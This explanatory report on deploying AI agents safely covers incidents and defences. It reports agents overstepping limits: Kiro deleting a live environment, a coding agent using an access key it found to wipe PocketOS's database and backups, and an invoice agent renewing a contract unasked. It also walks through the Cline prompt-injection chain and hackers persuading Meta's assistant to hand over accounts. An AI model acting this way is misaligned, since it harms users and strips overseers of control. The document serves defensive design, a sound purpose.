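In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had suffered a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Employees said the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required, and that an AI tool had been involved in another recent outage.

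Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. The engineer had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It called the claim of a second outage in its cloud business entirely false. It also said it had since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

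Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about whether Kiro or the overly broad permissions deserve the blame, although Amazon did not deny that Kiro was involved and the sources did not deny that the permissions were too broad. In both accounts, one engineer and an agent could destroy part of a live system without anyone else checking. Amazon's remedy was to bring in a second person.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping business. On March 5, 2026, a disruption to its website and app kept many customers from completing purchases for about six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed changes made with the help of generative AI among the contributing factors. It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Business Insider, citing internal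 documents, reported that the March 5 outage led to 6.3 million lost orders.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's account. It said that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki page.

If Amazon is right, the March outages are not evidence about merging AI-written code. They do show how much damage a single bad change can do in a large system, whoever wrote it. The wiki case also shows that a person can make a bad decision when their information is wrong. The engineer had the final say but relied on the same outdated page as the tool.

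### The outages of November 2026

Within days of a series of outages in the United States in November 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on television that AI could be behind them. According to Edwards (2026), in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, he passed on a technology expert's idea that programs which write code and repair themselves could set off a chain of further changes. The affected organisations gave more ordinary explanations, which differed from one outage to the next.

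Microsoft's email and office services failed on Thursday, November 12. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the servers that handle connections to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto them, and North American use was at its daily peak. The servers could normally have handled all three at once, but the defect made them stop responding under the load. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers in a key part of the network were down at the worst point.

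The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights across the country for several hours. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reports that early investigations pointed to a contractor's work on old equipment at a remote site. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) cites sources who said that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash. None of these explanations for the Microsoft and FAA failures involves AI.

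The evidence is different for the banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified network also went down. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked these outages to badly implemented security patches. AI models had found flaws in the organisations' software, and technical teams were hurrying to repair them before attackers could find them with similar models. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation.

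JPMorgan Chase's own statement was narrower. Its spokesman blamed a software bug in a hardware system on the bank's premises and said that other banks were affected only when they dealt with Chase, according to *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026). A hurried patch could have introduced such a bug, but the bank did not say that one did. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that administration officials said the outages were not connected, though some of them could still have had the same kind of cause.

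Where there is a link to AI, it is that AI helped find the flaws. This does not establish that AI wrote the faulty patches or that anyone released them unread. AI clearly increased the amount of work. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with patching. One security specialist told her that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime.

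A team with a patch for a security flaw has to weigh the risk that releasing it at once will break something against the risk that an attacker will exploit the flaw during a week of testing. When AI finds eight times as many flaws, a team with the same number of testers can give each patch only an eighth of the time. Agents that write routine code changes put the same pressure on reviewers, even if each change is as good as before.

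### Whether a merged change can be undone

Developers often defend unreviewed merges by pointing out that code is easy to restore. Version-control systems keep every earlier state of a project's code, and a developer can revert a merge by creating a new change that cancels it. If an agent changes a button to an unreadable colour, reverting the merge takes a minute or two, and users see no trace of the mistake afterwards.

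Reverting a merged change becomes harder as other people build on it. Suppose an agent combines two similar functions into one, and over the next three weeks developers write ten features that call the new function. If the team then finds a fault and reverts the change, all ten features stop working. The team has to repair the combined function or rewrite the features, and either takes much longer than reverting the change on the first day would have.

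In a busy project, a merged change can soon become hard to revert, because later edits to the same files sometimes conflict with it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of agents' merges were followed within 30 days by a bug fix in at least one of the same files. The share followed by any further edit to those files must be higher, since this figure counts only bug fixes.

Some faults also stay hidden for longer than that period. Spiker reports that in July Microsoft began releasing the change behind its November outage, and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. A study that follows changes for 30 days would have recorded it as a success. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because the test machines had fewer processing cores and a different mix of traffic. Staged release, in which a company tries a change on a few users first, would not have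 helped much either, because the defect appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions.

Reverting code also does not restore data. Suppose an agent tidies up the code that saves customers' phone numbers, and the new version drops the country code. If a developer reverts the change a month later, the program will save new numbers correctly, but those saved during that month will still lack their country codes. The company might be able to work out the missing codes from customers' addresses, or recover some from a backup.

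An agent can destroy data much faster than that. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a public post by Jer Crane, the company's founder, the agent, Cursor running a Claude model, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held both the live data and its backups, so a single command deleted both in about nine seconds. Crane said the most recent other copy was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

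Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, emphasized different points, saying that the customer had given an AI a key with full permissions and that the agent had used an old interface that lacked Railway's usual delay before deleting anything. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to that interface.

The deletion turned out to be reversible, but PocketOS could not have known that beforehand or reversed it alone. Requiring human review of every pull request would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent never opened one. It ran a command directly on a live system, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon. A delay before deletion has very little downside and gives people time to notice and cancel a mistaken command, whether a person or an agent issued it.

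## When a minor task carries major permissions

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine job in a test environment. The damage it could do depended on the access key it found, not on the task it was given. A deployer therefore can't tell from the task alone whether an agent's errors will stay contained.

### Task stakes and permission stakes

An agent's task stakes are the harm it can do by performing its assigned job badly, and its permission stakes are the harm it can do with all its access, including access the job doesn't require. A triage agent that mislabels a bug report wastes perhaps $10 of a developer's time. If an attacker can use the same agent to reach the credentials for publishing new versions of the program, its permission stakes include malware on every user's computer.

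OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, has a similar measure called the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply stops the agent from sending a bad one by itself, but doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records.

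Permissions determine Christiano's ρ, the most damage that any single decision can do, so a deployer who estimates ρ from the task will often set it far too low. Suppose a triage agent handles 1,000 reports a month and mislabels 4% of them, and each wrong label costs $10, for a monthly loss of $400. Suppose also that each month there is a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker uses the agent to publish a malicious release, which would cost $2 million. That adds an expected loss of $2,000 a month, five times the cost of the wrong labels. Reviewing the labels would not reduce this expected loss, because an attacker could misuse the agent while it still labeled the report correctly.

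This standard has to account for likelihood as well as the worst case, or almost every job would count as high-stakes. A filing clerk with a key to the building could burn it down, but few clerks want to, and a stranger would find it hard to talk one into it. When an agent reads text from strangers, however, an attacker can choose the text and keep trying, so the agent's error rate on ordinary work is a poor guide to how often the worst case will happen.

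An agent can also exceed its task when no attacker is involved. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

Software commonly has more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that projects run on the platform. Excess permissions matter more when an agent holds them, because a fixed script uses only those its author wrote into it. The same paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. According to *PRISM* (2026), mainstream systems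 give an agent every available tool for the whole session, which avoids having to determine what each step requires.

### Cline's triage agent

On December 21, 2025, the makers of the coding tool Cline added an agent, built on Claude, to read new bug reports and write a first response. On February 17, 2026, someone used one of Cline's credentials to publish an altered version of its command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and the security researcher Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describe a chain of permissions that could lead from the agent to the altered release.

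| Link in the chain | What allowed it |
|---|---|
| A stranger starts the agent | Anyone with a GitHub account could do so by opening a bug report |
| The stranger's text makes the agent run commands | The agent had a tool for running commands |
| The triage job affects the release job | Both jobs had access to the same store of saved files |
| An attacker obtains the publishing credentials | The release job held them while using files from that store |
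| Credentials for test versions work for ordinary releases | The publishing services gave both the same rights |
| A stolen credential still works after the flaw is fixed | Cline deleted the wrong one |

The cache, a store of saved files that makes later jobs faster, is the easiest of these to overlook. GitHub made it available even to jobs that had no use for it. The triage job's listed GitHub permissions let it read the code but write only to bug reports. A maintainer who checked that list would have had little reason to connect the agent with Cline's releases.

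Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1 and tried three more times to reach Cline, but received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its own credentials, but it deleted the wrong one for npm, the service from which developers install the command-line program. The management page Cline used to check its work did not show the credential that was still active. On February 10, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline told him the next day that it had revoked them all.

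The altered release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a security blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. An outside monitoring service had flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026).

The altered release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without the user's consent, and changed nothing else in the program. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. That rating is fair for what happened, but the damage was small because the attacker chose a harmless addition. The attacker could have used the same credential to release a program that stole passwords. Cline's code editor extension, which had about five million installs, was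 also at risk until Cline replaced the extension's credentials on February 9.

Nobody has publicly established how the attacker got the credential. Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the project and says he did not openly test it on Cline's own. He found suspicious failures in Cline's release jobs between January 31 and February 3, which suggest that someone else had tampered with the cache. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. The blog that LWN quotes presents this route as fact. This route is the most likely explanation, but Cline's account describes only what an attacker could have done with the agent.

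Other projects have similar flaws. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a scan of 13,392 workflows that use AI agents. The researchers confirmed 496 flaws that could let text from outsiders steer an agent or a later script. The harm each flaw could cause depends on what its workflow can access.

### Meta's account-recovery assistant

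In March 2026, Meta (2026) introduced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could act on requests as well as answer questions, typically in under five seconds. Its announcement listed password resets alongside routine tasks such as updating profile settings. For an honest user, a failed reset wastes a few minutes. But anyone who receives an account's reset link can take over the account, so an assistant with permission to send the link can give control of the account to the wrong person.

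People used Meta's AI assistant to take over Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker asks the assistant to connect somebody else's account to a new email address. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant then sent that address a code for resetting the password. The hackers said this failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

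The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register of breaches that companies must report, lists 20,225 people as affected. It gives April 17 as the date the breach began and May 31 as the date it was discovered. SecurityWeek reports that Meta told the state the true number could be lower, because the accounts' real owners may have reset some of these passwords. The end date is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that users described new takeovers the day after a Meta spokesman said the problem was fixed.

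Almost none of the usual reasons for skipping review applied. The attackers could read private messages, and Meta can't undo that by returning the account. The abuse went on for about six weeks before Meta discovered it, and the same request could work on any account without two-factor authentication. Users bore most of the loss, and some told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about it.

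Meta and the press describe the cause differently. In a letter to the state, which SecurityWeek quotes at length, Meta says the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address the person gave matched the one on the account. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. A security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared the chatbot to human support staff, whom a persuasive caller can also talk into granting access.

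In both versions, a person supplied an address, the assistant passed on the request, and no part of the system refused it. The versions differ over which part should have refused it, and that affects the remedy.

If the fault was that the model is too easily persuaded, Meta might train it to be more suspicious. But a more suspicious model would turn away some real customers and still send links to some thieves, because a thief and a customer who has lost access to an old email account can type exactly the same request. If the fault was a missing check, Meta can have ordinary software compare the two addresses and refuse to send the link when they differ. The software would then block the link even if someone persuaded the model to send it.

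Ordinary software should do the check, whichever version is right. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thought this case hardly qualified as prompt injection. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to a function that could complete an account takeover in one step (Willison, 2026).

Even if Meta's explanation is right, the assistant mattered because it gave strangers a new way to reach the faulty code. A tester who asked it to send a reset link to an unregistered address would probably have found the bug quickly. Someone reading a sample of completed resets might also have noticed the mismatched addresses. According to Whittaker, Meta has disabled the assistant, removed the code that let it reset accounts and begun checking its other chatbots.

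### Giving the agent less access

Computer scientists have recommended since the 1970s giving a program only the access its job requires, a principle known as least privilege. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies it to agents together with another old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Meta's assistant was a confused deputy because it could start password resets and did so for people with no right to the account.

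*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several ways a deployer can restrict an agent's access. The deployer can hide some tools from the agent, or allow a tool only when the current step needs it. It can limit what the agent enters into a tool, for example by allowing refunds only for the order under discussion, up to $50, and only to the card used for payment. It can also remove sensitive details from the data a tool returns. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the deployer can give the second one only the access that part requires, so an agent asked to translate a customer's message would not get the support agent's refund tool.

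These limits make an agent less useful because they block some legitimate actions along with the harmful ones. An agent with few tools also can't deal with requests nobody foresaw. The same paper recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as how many attacks a system stops.

Cline removed its triage agent and has said that any future automation will only read material, not run commands. That gives up a lot of usefulness, because a read-only agent can sort reports but can't run the program to check whether a crash is real, which the Next.js agent does. A project that wants those checks can run the agent on a temporary machine with no shared cache and no route to the project's credentials. This takes effort to set up, and each run is slower because nothing is saved from earlier runs.

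Checking each agent separately can miss dangerous combinations of permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for them at the design stage. For example, one agent might save summaries of customer complaints in a shared folder, while another emails documents from that folder to suppliers. Each has reasonable permissions for its own job, but together they can send customers' details outside the company.

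Deployers can also try to make agents more cautious with the access they have. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests instructions that tell agents to prefer the least powerful tool, and proposes training them to treat stronger ones as a last resort. This could prevent accidents, but the stronger tool would still be available to an attacker.

### Checks that the model cannot waive

OpenAI's guide recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so a refund limit belongs in the payment system and not just in the agent's instructions. It also warns against relying only on advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews requests, when an action must never happen automatically.

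Some companies sell filters that try to detect prompt injections before the agent reads them. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that catching 95% of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one. A deployer could block an account after several failures, but the attacker can open new accounts and learn from what failed.

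*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design called CaMeL, in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a set of rules. If someone hides a false address in a document, the software can detect that the address came from an untrusted source and refuse to send private files there. In a standard test, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks, and agents completed tasks about as well as they did without it.

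The main drawback is that the first model has to plan without seeing the material. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers had to document the format of each tool's output in advance, because the model writes code to handle results it has not yet seen. The researchers consider this a modest, one-time task. The design works well for reading a bug report and choosing one of five labels, but it is harder to apply to investigating an unfamiliar crash, where each step depends on what the last one revealed.

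Ordinary software can enforce only the rules someone has written. A list of approved suppliers and a spending limit would not stop OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing the subscription, because the payment satisfies both. The software can also have bugs, as it did at Meta, so a deployer should test it with requests it should reject.

A strict check also excludes some legitimate users. If Meta sends reset links only to the address already on an account, people who have lost access to that address can't use the assistant, and they are among those who need it most. Meta could offer them an identity check, or send a warning to the old address and wait several days before making the change. Either would protect the owner better than an instant reset, but an owner locked out by a thief would also have to wait.

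### Separate credentials

Cline's credentials for nightly test versions could also publish ordinary releases. Khan recommended publishing the test versions under a different name, with credentials that work only for them. Anyone who stole those credentials could then reach only people who had chosen to install test versions, but the maintainers would have to look after two sets of packages and accounts. Khan also advised against using the cache in any job that holds publishing credentials. Cline has adopted this second recommendation, although it makes each build a few minutes slower.

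Cline has also stopped using long-lived credentials for npm. GitHub now confirms to npm which job is publishing a release, so there is no permanent credential for an attacker to steal or for the company to forget to delete. But a developer can't publish an urgent fix from their own computer if GitHub is down. The change wouldn't help if an attacker gained control of the release job itself, so it is still important to keep that job away from the shared cache.

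OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials are separate operations. Cline stopped its agent within half an hour of Khan's disclosure, but the npm credential worked for another eight days. Cline now tests that an old credential fails instead of relying on a management page.

The same approach works well in customer support. For each conversation, a company can issue a temporary credential that opens only that customer's records. A customer who manipulates the agent can then reach only their own data. The agent can't see other customers' cases, so it can't notice that fifty people have the same problem. The company can give that job to a separate program that never talks to customers.

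### Limits on combining permissions

Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. When an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it send the data to an attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to cover sabotage as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". A support agent normally has all three, and the table shows what a company would lose by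 removing each one.

| Property removed | What the support agent can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Act on requests typed by staff | Customers can't use the agent directly |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Answer questions from public help pages | The agent can't look up an order |
| Changes and outside communication | Look up records and prepare refunds and replies for staff to approve | Customers wait, and the company pays for review |

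Meta published this rule less than five months before it launched its support assistant. The assistant took requests from strangers, had access to private accounts and could change them, so under the rule it needed approval or a reliable check. Comparing the email addresses would have been such a check if it had worked.

The rule is also easy to misapply. Cline's agent read strangers' reports and could run commands, but the only secret it held directly was a key for using Claude. A maintainer might have overlooked that key and counted only two properties, even though the shared cache also gave the agent a route to the publishing credentials.

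An agent can sometimes have all three properties at different times. Meta describes an agent that uses the internet, then permanently disables outside communication before it opens internal systems. A triage agent could search the web for a reported error, then go offline to compare it with confidential security reports. It could not return to the web if those reports raised a new question, and a person would have to pass on its findings.

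Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, but no account of the incident mentions untrustworthy input, so the agent may have been complying with the rule when it deleted the database.

In other cases the rule is stricter than necessary, because it is based on how many of the properties an agent has, not on how much harm they allow. For example, a support agent might have all three properties but be able to refund only up to $50 per order, to the card used for the purchase, with the payment system capping its refunds at $2,000 a day. If the company notices fraud within five days, an attacker can cost it at most $10,000 in refunds, and many companies could reasonably accept that risk without having someone approve each refund. On a busy day,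 such as after a faulty batch of products, the cap will also delay some honest refunds until an employee raises it.

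## Rules for handing a case to a human

When a refund cap stops an agent from paying a customer, someone else has to take over the case. Escalation rules determine which cases go to a human before the agent answers or acts. They let a deployer pay for human attention on only some cases, but they have to pick out the right ones before anyone knows whether the agent would have got them wrong.

### What triggers an escalation

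Deployers can escalate a case because of its subject, the type of action it needs, the agent's low confidence, repeated failure, or the customer's request for a person.

A subject rule sends every case about fraud, safety or a legal threat to a human. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) gives the example of a customer who writes "my card was stolen". If the agent replies with an outdated phone number, the customer loses critical minutes. The rule works only if the software recognises the subject. A customer who writes "there's a payment here I don't remember" may be reporting the same theft without using any of the expected words. Language models recognise varied wording better than keyword lists do. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them. In testing, more than 90% of its handovers were necessary, and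 it handed over more than 90% of the customers who needed a person, though it could still have missed almost one in ten.

Rules about actions are easier to enforce, because ordinary software can check each tool call. A company might require a human for any refund above $50, any change of account email and any deletion. In a code base, it might also require one for any change to how long the system keeps backups. A customer can get around a refund limit by asking for ten refunds of $50, unless the limit applies to the total. These rules also don't prevent bad advice, such as the wrong answer about a bereavement fare.

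A confidence rule escalates when the agent seems unsure. It can catch problems that nobody listed in advance, but it misses confident mistakes.

The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* detects repeated failure by counting failed clarifications and requests for a person, and it uses fixed rules to decide when to hand over the case. It resets the count when the conversation moves to a new subject, so a customer who has one failed clarification on each of three problems might never reach the limit. The trigger also acts late by design, because it waits for repeated failure.

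The simplest rule is to hand over a case when the customer asks for a person, which some laws require. But some customers will ask before describing a problem the agent could solve in seconds, and others won't ask because they don't know that anything is wrong.

Tech With RJ argues that a language model should not decide when to escalate. A customer can tell it to treat a fraud case as routine, its decisions can change when the developer updates it, and a model that both decides and answers tends to answer rather than escalate. In Tech With RJ's design, a short program with no model in it makes the decision. The design came ninth of 1,349 entries in a programming contest, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how it would perform with real customers. The program relies on signals about each ticket, and if a model produces those signals, a customer may still be able to manipulate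 them.

### Early and late handovers

The table shows results from the Taobao experiment, comparing the chats handed to a human for each reason with similar chats that humans handled from the start.

| Reason for the handover | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software found a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | no clear difference | no clear difference |
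| Software found frustration | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | up 6 percentage points | down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | down 3.2 percentage points | down 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues found that the handovers for frustration came late in the chat. The workers who took over these chats replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution than workers in the other groups, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation and put in less effort.

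Lateness probably does not explain the whole gap. The researchers matched chats by how they began, so they compared customers who had become angry with customers who mostly had not, and anger lowers ratings whoever is answering. The fall in repeat contacts when workers stepped in is also only weakly significant. Still, by the time software detects frustration, the customer has already had a bad experience. A company can avoid some of these bad experiences by escalating after the second failed attempt, whatever the customer's tone.

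### The threshold formula

A deployer can calculate how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. Let s be the chance that the agent is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and h the cost of having a human handle the case.

If the agent answers, the expected loss is (1 − s)·L. If a human takes the case and makes no mistakes, the cost is h. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

(1 − s)·L > h, which is the same as s < 1 − h/L.

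DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimate of s is accurate. The formula resembles the break-even rule for review, but it uses each case's chance of error instead of the average error rate.

Suppose a human takes eight minutes over a case and costs $45 an hour, so h is $6. If a mistake would cost $40, the agent should escalate when it is less than 85% sure (1 − 6/40). If a mistake would cost $400, the threshold rises to 98.5%. If a mistake would cost less than $6, escalation is never worth the money.

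The threshold also depends on whose losses the deployer counts. In the bereavement fare example, an airline that counted only its own average loss of $60 would let the agent answer at 90% confidence. If it also counted the customer's loss, the total would be $600 and the threshold would rise to 99%.

Human mistakes reduce the benefit of escalating. If a human gets 3% of such cases wrong, and each error costs the same as an agent's, both thresholds fall by three percentage points, to 82% and 95.5%.

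### Coverage and error

The engineer C. K. Chow published this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines, such as those that read printed characters. A machine could reject a character and leave it for a person. Chow showed that the best policy was to reject whenever the machine's chance of being right fell below a cut-off, which depended on how bad an error was compared with a rejection.

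Machine-learning researchers now call this selective prediction. They describe a system by its coverage (the share of cases it answers) and its error rate on those cases. Raising the cut-off usually lowers both. In related work on "learning to defer", researchers train a system to consider how well the human would do, since there is little point in handing over a case the human would also get wrong.

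Suppose an agent receives 1,000 cases. It has a 99% chance of being right on each of 600 cases, 90% on each of another 250 and 60% on each of the remaining 150. The table shows the total cost of errors and human handling when h is $6.

| Cases the agent answers | Coverage | Error rate on its answers | Total cost if an error costs $40 | Total cost if an error costs $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.1% | $3,640 | $36,400 |
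| Those with at least a 90% chance | 85% | 3.6% | $2,140 | $13,300 |
| Only those with a 99% chance | 60% | 1.0% | $2,640 | $4,800 |
| None | 0% | none | $6,000 | $6,000 |

When each error costs $40, the company does best if the agent answers 85% of cases. When each error costs $400, it does best at 60%, and answering 85% would cost nearly three times as much. A company that sets one threshold for both kinds of case will therefore waste money on at least one.

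### Whether agents know when they are wrong

The easiest way to get a value for s in the formula is to ask the model how confident it is. The answer is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning it is right about 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence. The model must also give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A deployer can correct poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

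The best models do fairly well at stating their confidence on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same generation, which matters for routine work, where a company may choose a small model to save money. Very small models can do even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the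 time, whether or not they were right.

Most calibration errors are toward overconfidence, which is the dangerous direction. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does.

Agents that carry out long tasks are much less reliable judges of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult coding tasks, then asked the same models to estimate the chance that each finished change was correct. Their estimates averaged 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the changes worked. The estimates were also nearly useless for telling good changes from bad. When one success and one failure were picked at random, the model gave the success a higher score only 51%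 to 58% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

After rescaling, one model's estimates matched its average success rate almost perfectly, but this would not help a deployer decide which changes to escalate. If an agent reports about 35% for every change, a deployer using the threshold formula will escalate all of them or none.

Routine changes are easier than these tasks, and the models are about a year old, but newer work also finds overconfidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long search tasks, a model's average confidence was 77%, while its success rate was 31%. In October, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their results on average, although they judged their results more accurately when they had more information.

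Overconfidence loses the most money on cases where errors are expensive. Suppose an agent overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, and a human costs $6 per case. When the agent reports 85% on a case with a possible $40 loss, its true chance is 75%. The expected loss is $10, which is $4 more than the human would have cost. When it reports 98.5% on a case with a possible $400 loss, its true chance is 88.5%. The expected loss is $46, which is $40 more than the human would have cost.

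DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models make sensible escalation decisions when someone else supplies the value of s. They gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was, and asked them to act or escalate. One model was as likely to act as to escalate at 53% accuracy, while two others would still usually have escalated at 100%. So not all models favour answering, contrary to Tech With RJ's fear, but a deployer can't tell from a model's size or family whether it favours answering or escalating.

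Telling a model what errors cost helped mainly when it could also reason at length before deciding. With both, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training one small model to do the calculation step by step brought it to nearly 100%. Without the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its decisions became much worse. Models can learn the arithmetic easily, but they still need a reliable value for s.

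Several methods can improve confidence estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked the checking model to look for bugs rather than judge whether the change was correct. This cut the share of failed changes that received high confidence from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost per check from 23 to 52 cents. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from the agent's whole sequence of steps, and their method beat the alternatives they tested on eight benchmarks. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reads a signal inside the model that tracks its accuracy and adjusts the stated confidence to match, which made calibration four to seven times better. Companies that rent a model from its developer usually can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

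A company can also ignore the agent's reported confidence and measure how often it is right on each type of request. This works well when requests are common and losses are modest. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is right at least 98.5% of the time, as the $400 cases require, the company would have to check about 200 answers and find no errors. If it can't show this for a type of request, it is safer to escalate every such case than to trust a reported 99%.

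### How many people escalation needs

An agent that receives 10,000 cases a day and escalates 20% of them sends 2,000 to humans. At eight minutes each, these take about 267 hours. If each worker spends six hours a day on cases, the company needs about 45 people. Every extra percentage point of escalation adds about 13 hours of work a day, or about two more people.

Eight minutes seems realistic, since Taobao's chats lasted 462 seconds on average. But its workers handled about three chats at once and spent only 248 seconds actively working on each. At that rate, 23 people could handle the 2,000 cases, but the work would probably take between 23 and 45 because chats that the agent hands over tend to run longer.

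The number of escalations can also jump without warning. On February 27, 2026, Intercom announced that its support agent, Fin, was escalating "more than usual". According to Pingoru's *Intercom incident* (2026), Intercom had a fix in place 22 minutes after its first notice. If such a fault doubled the escalation rate for a whole day, the company in the example would need another 45 people.

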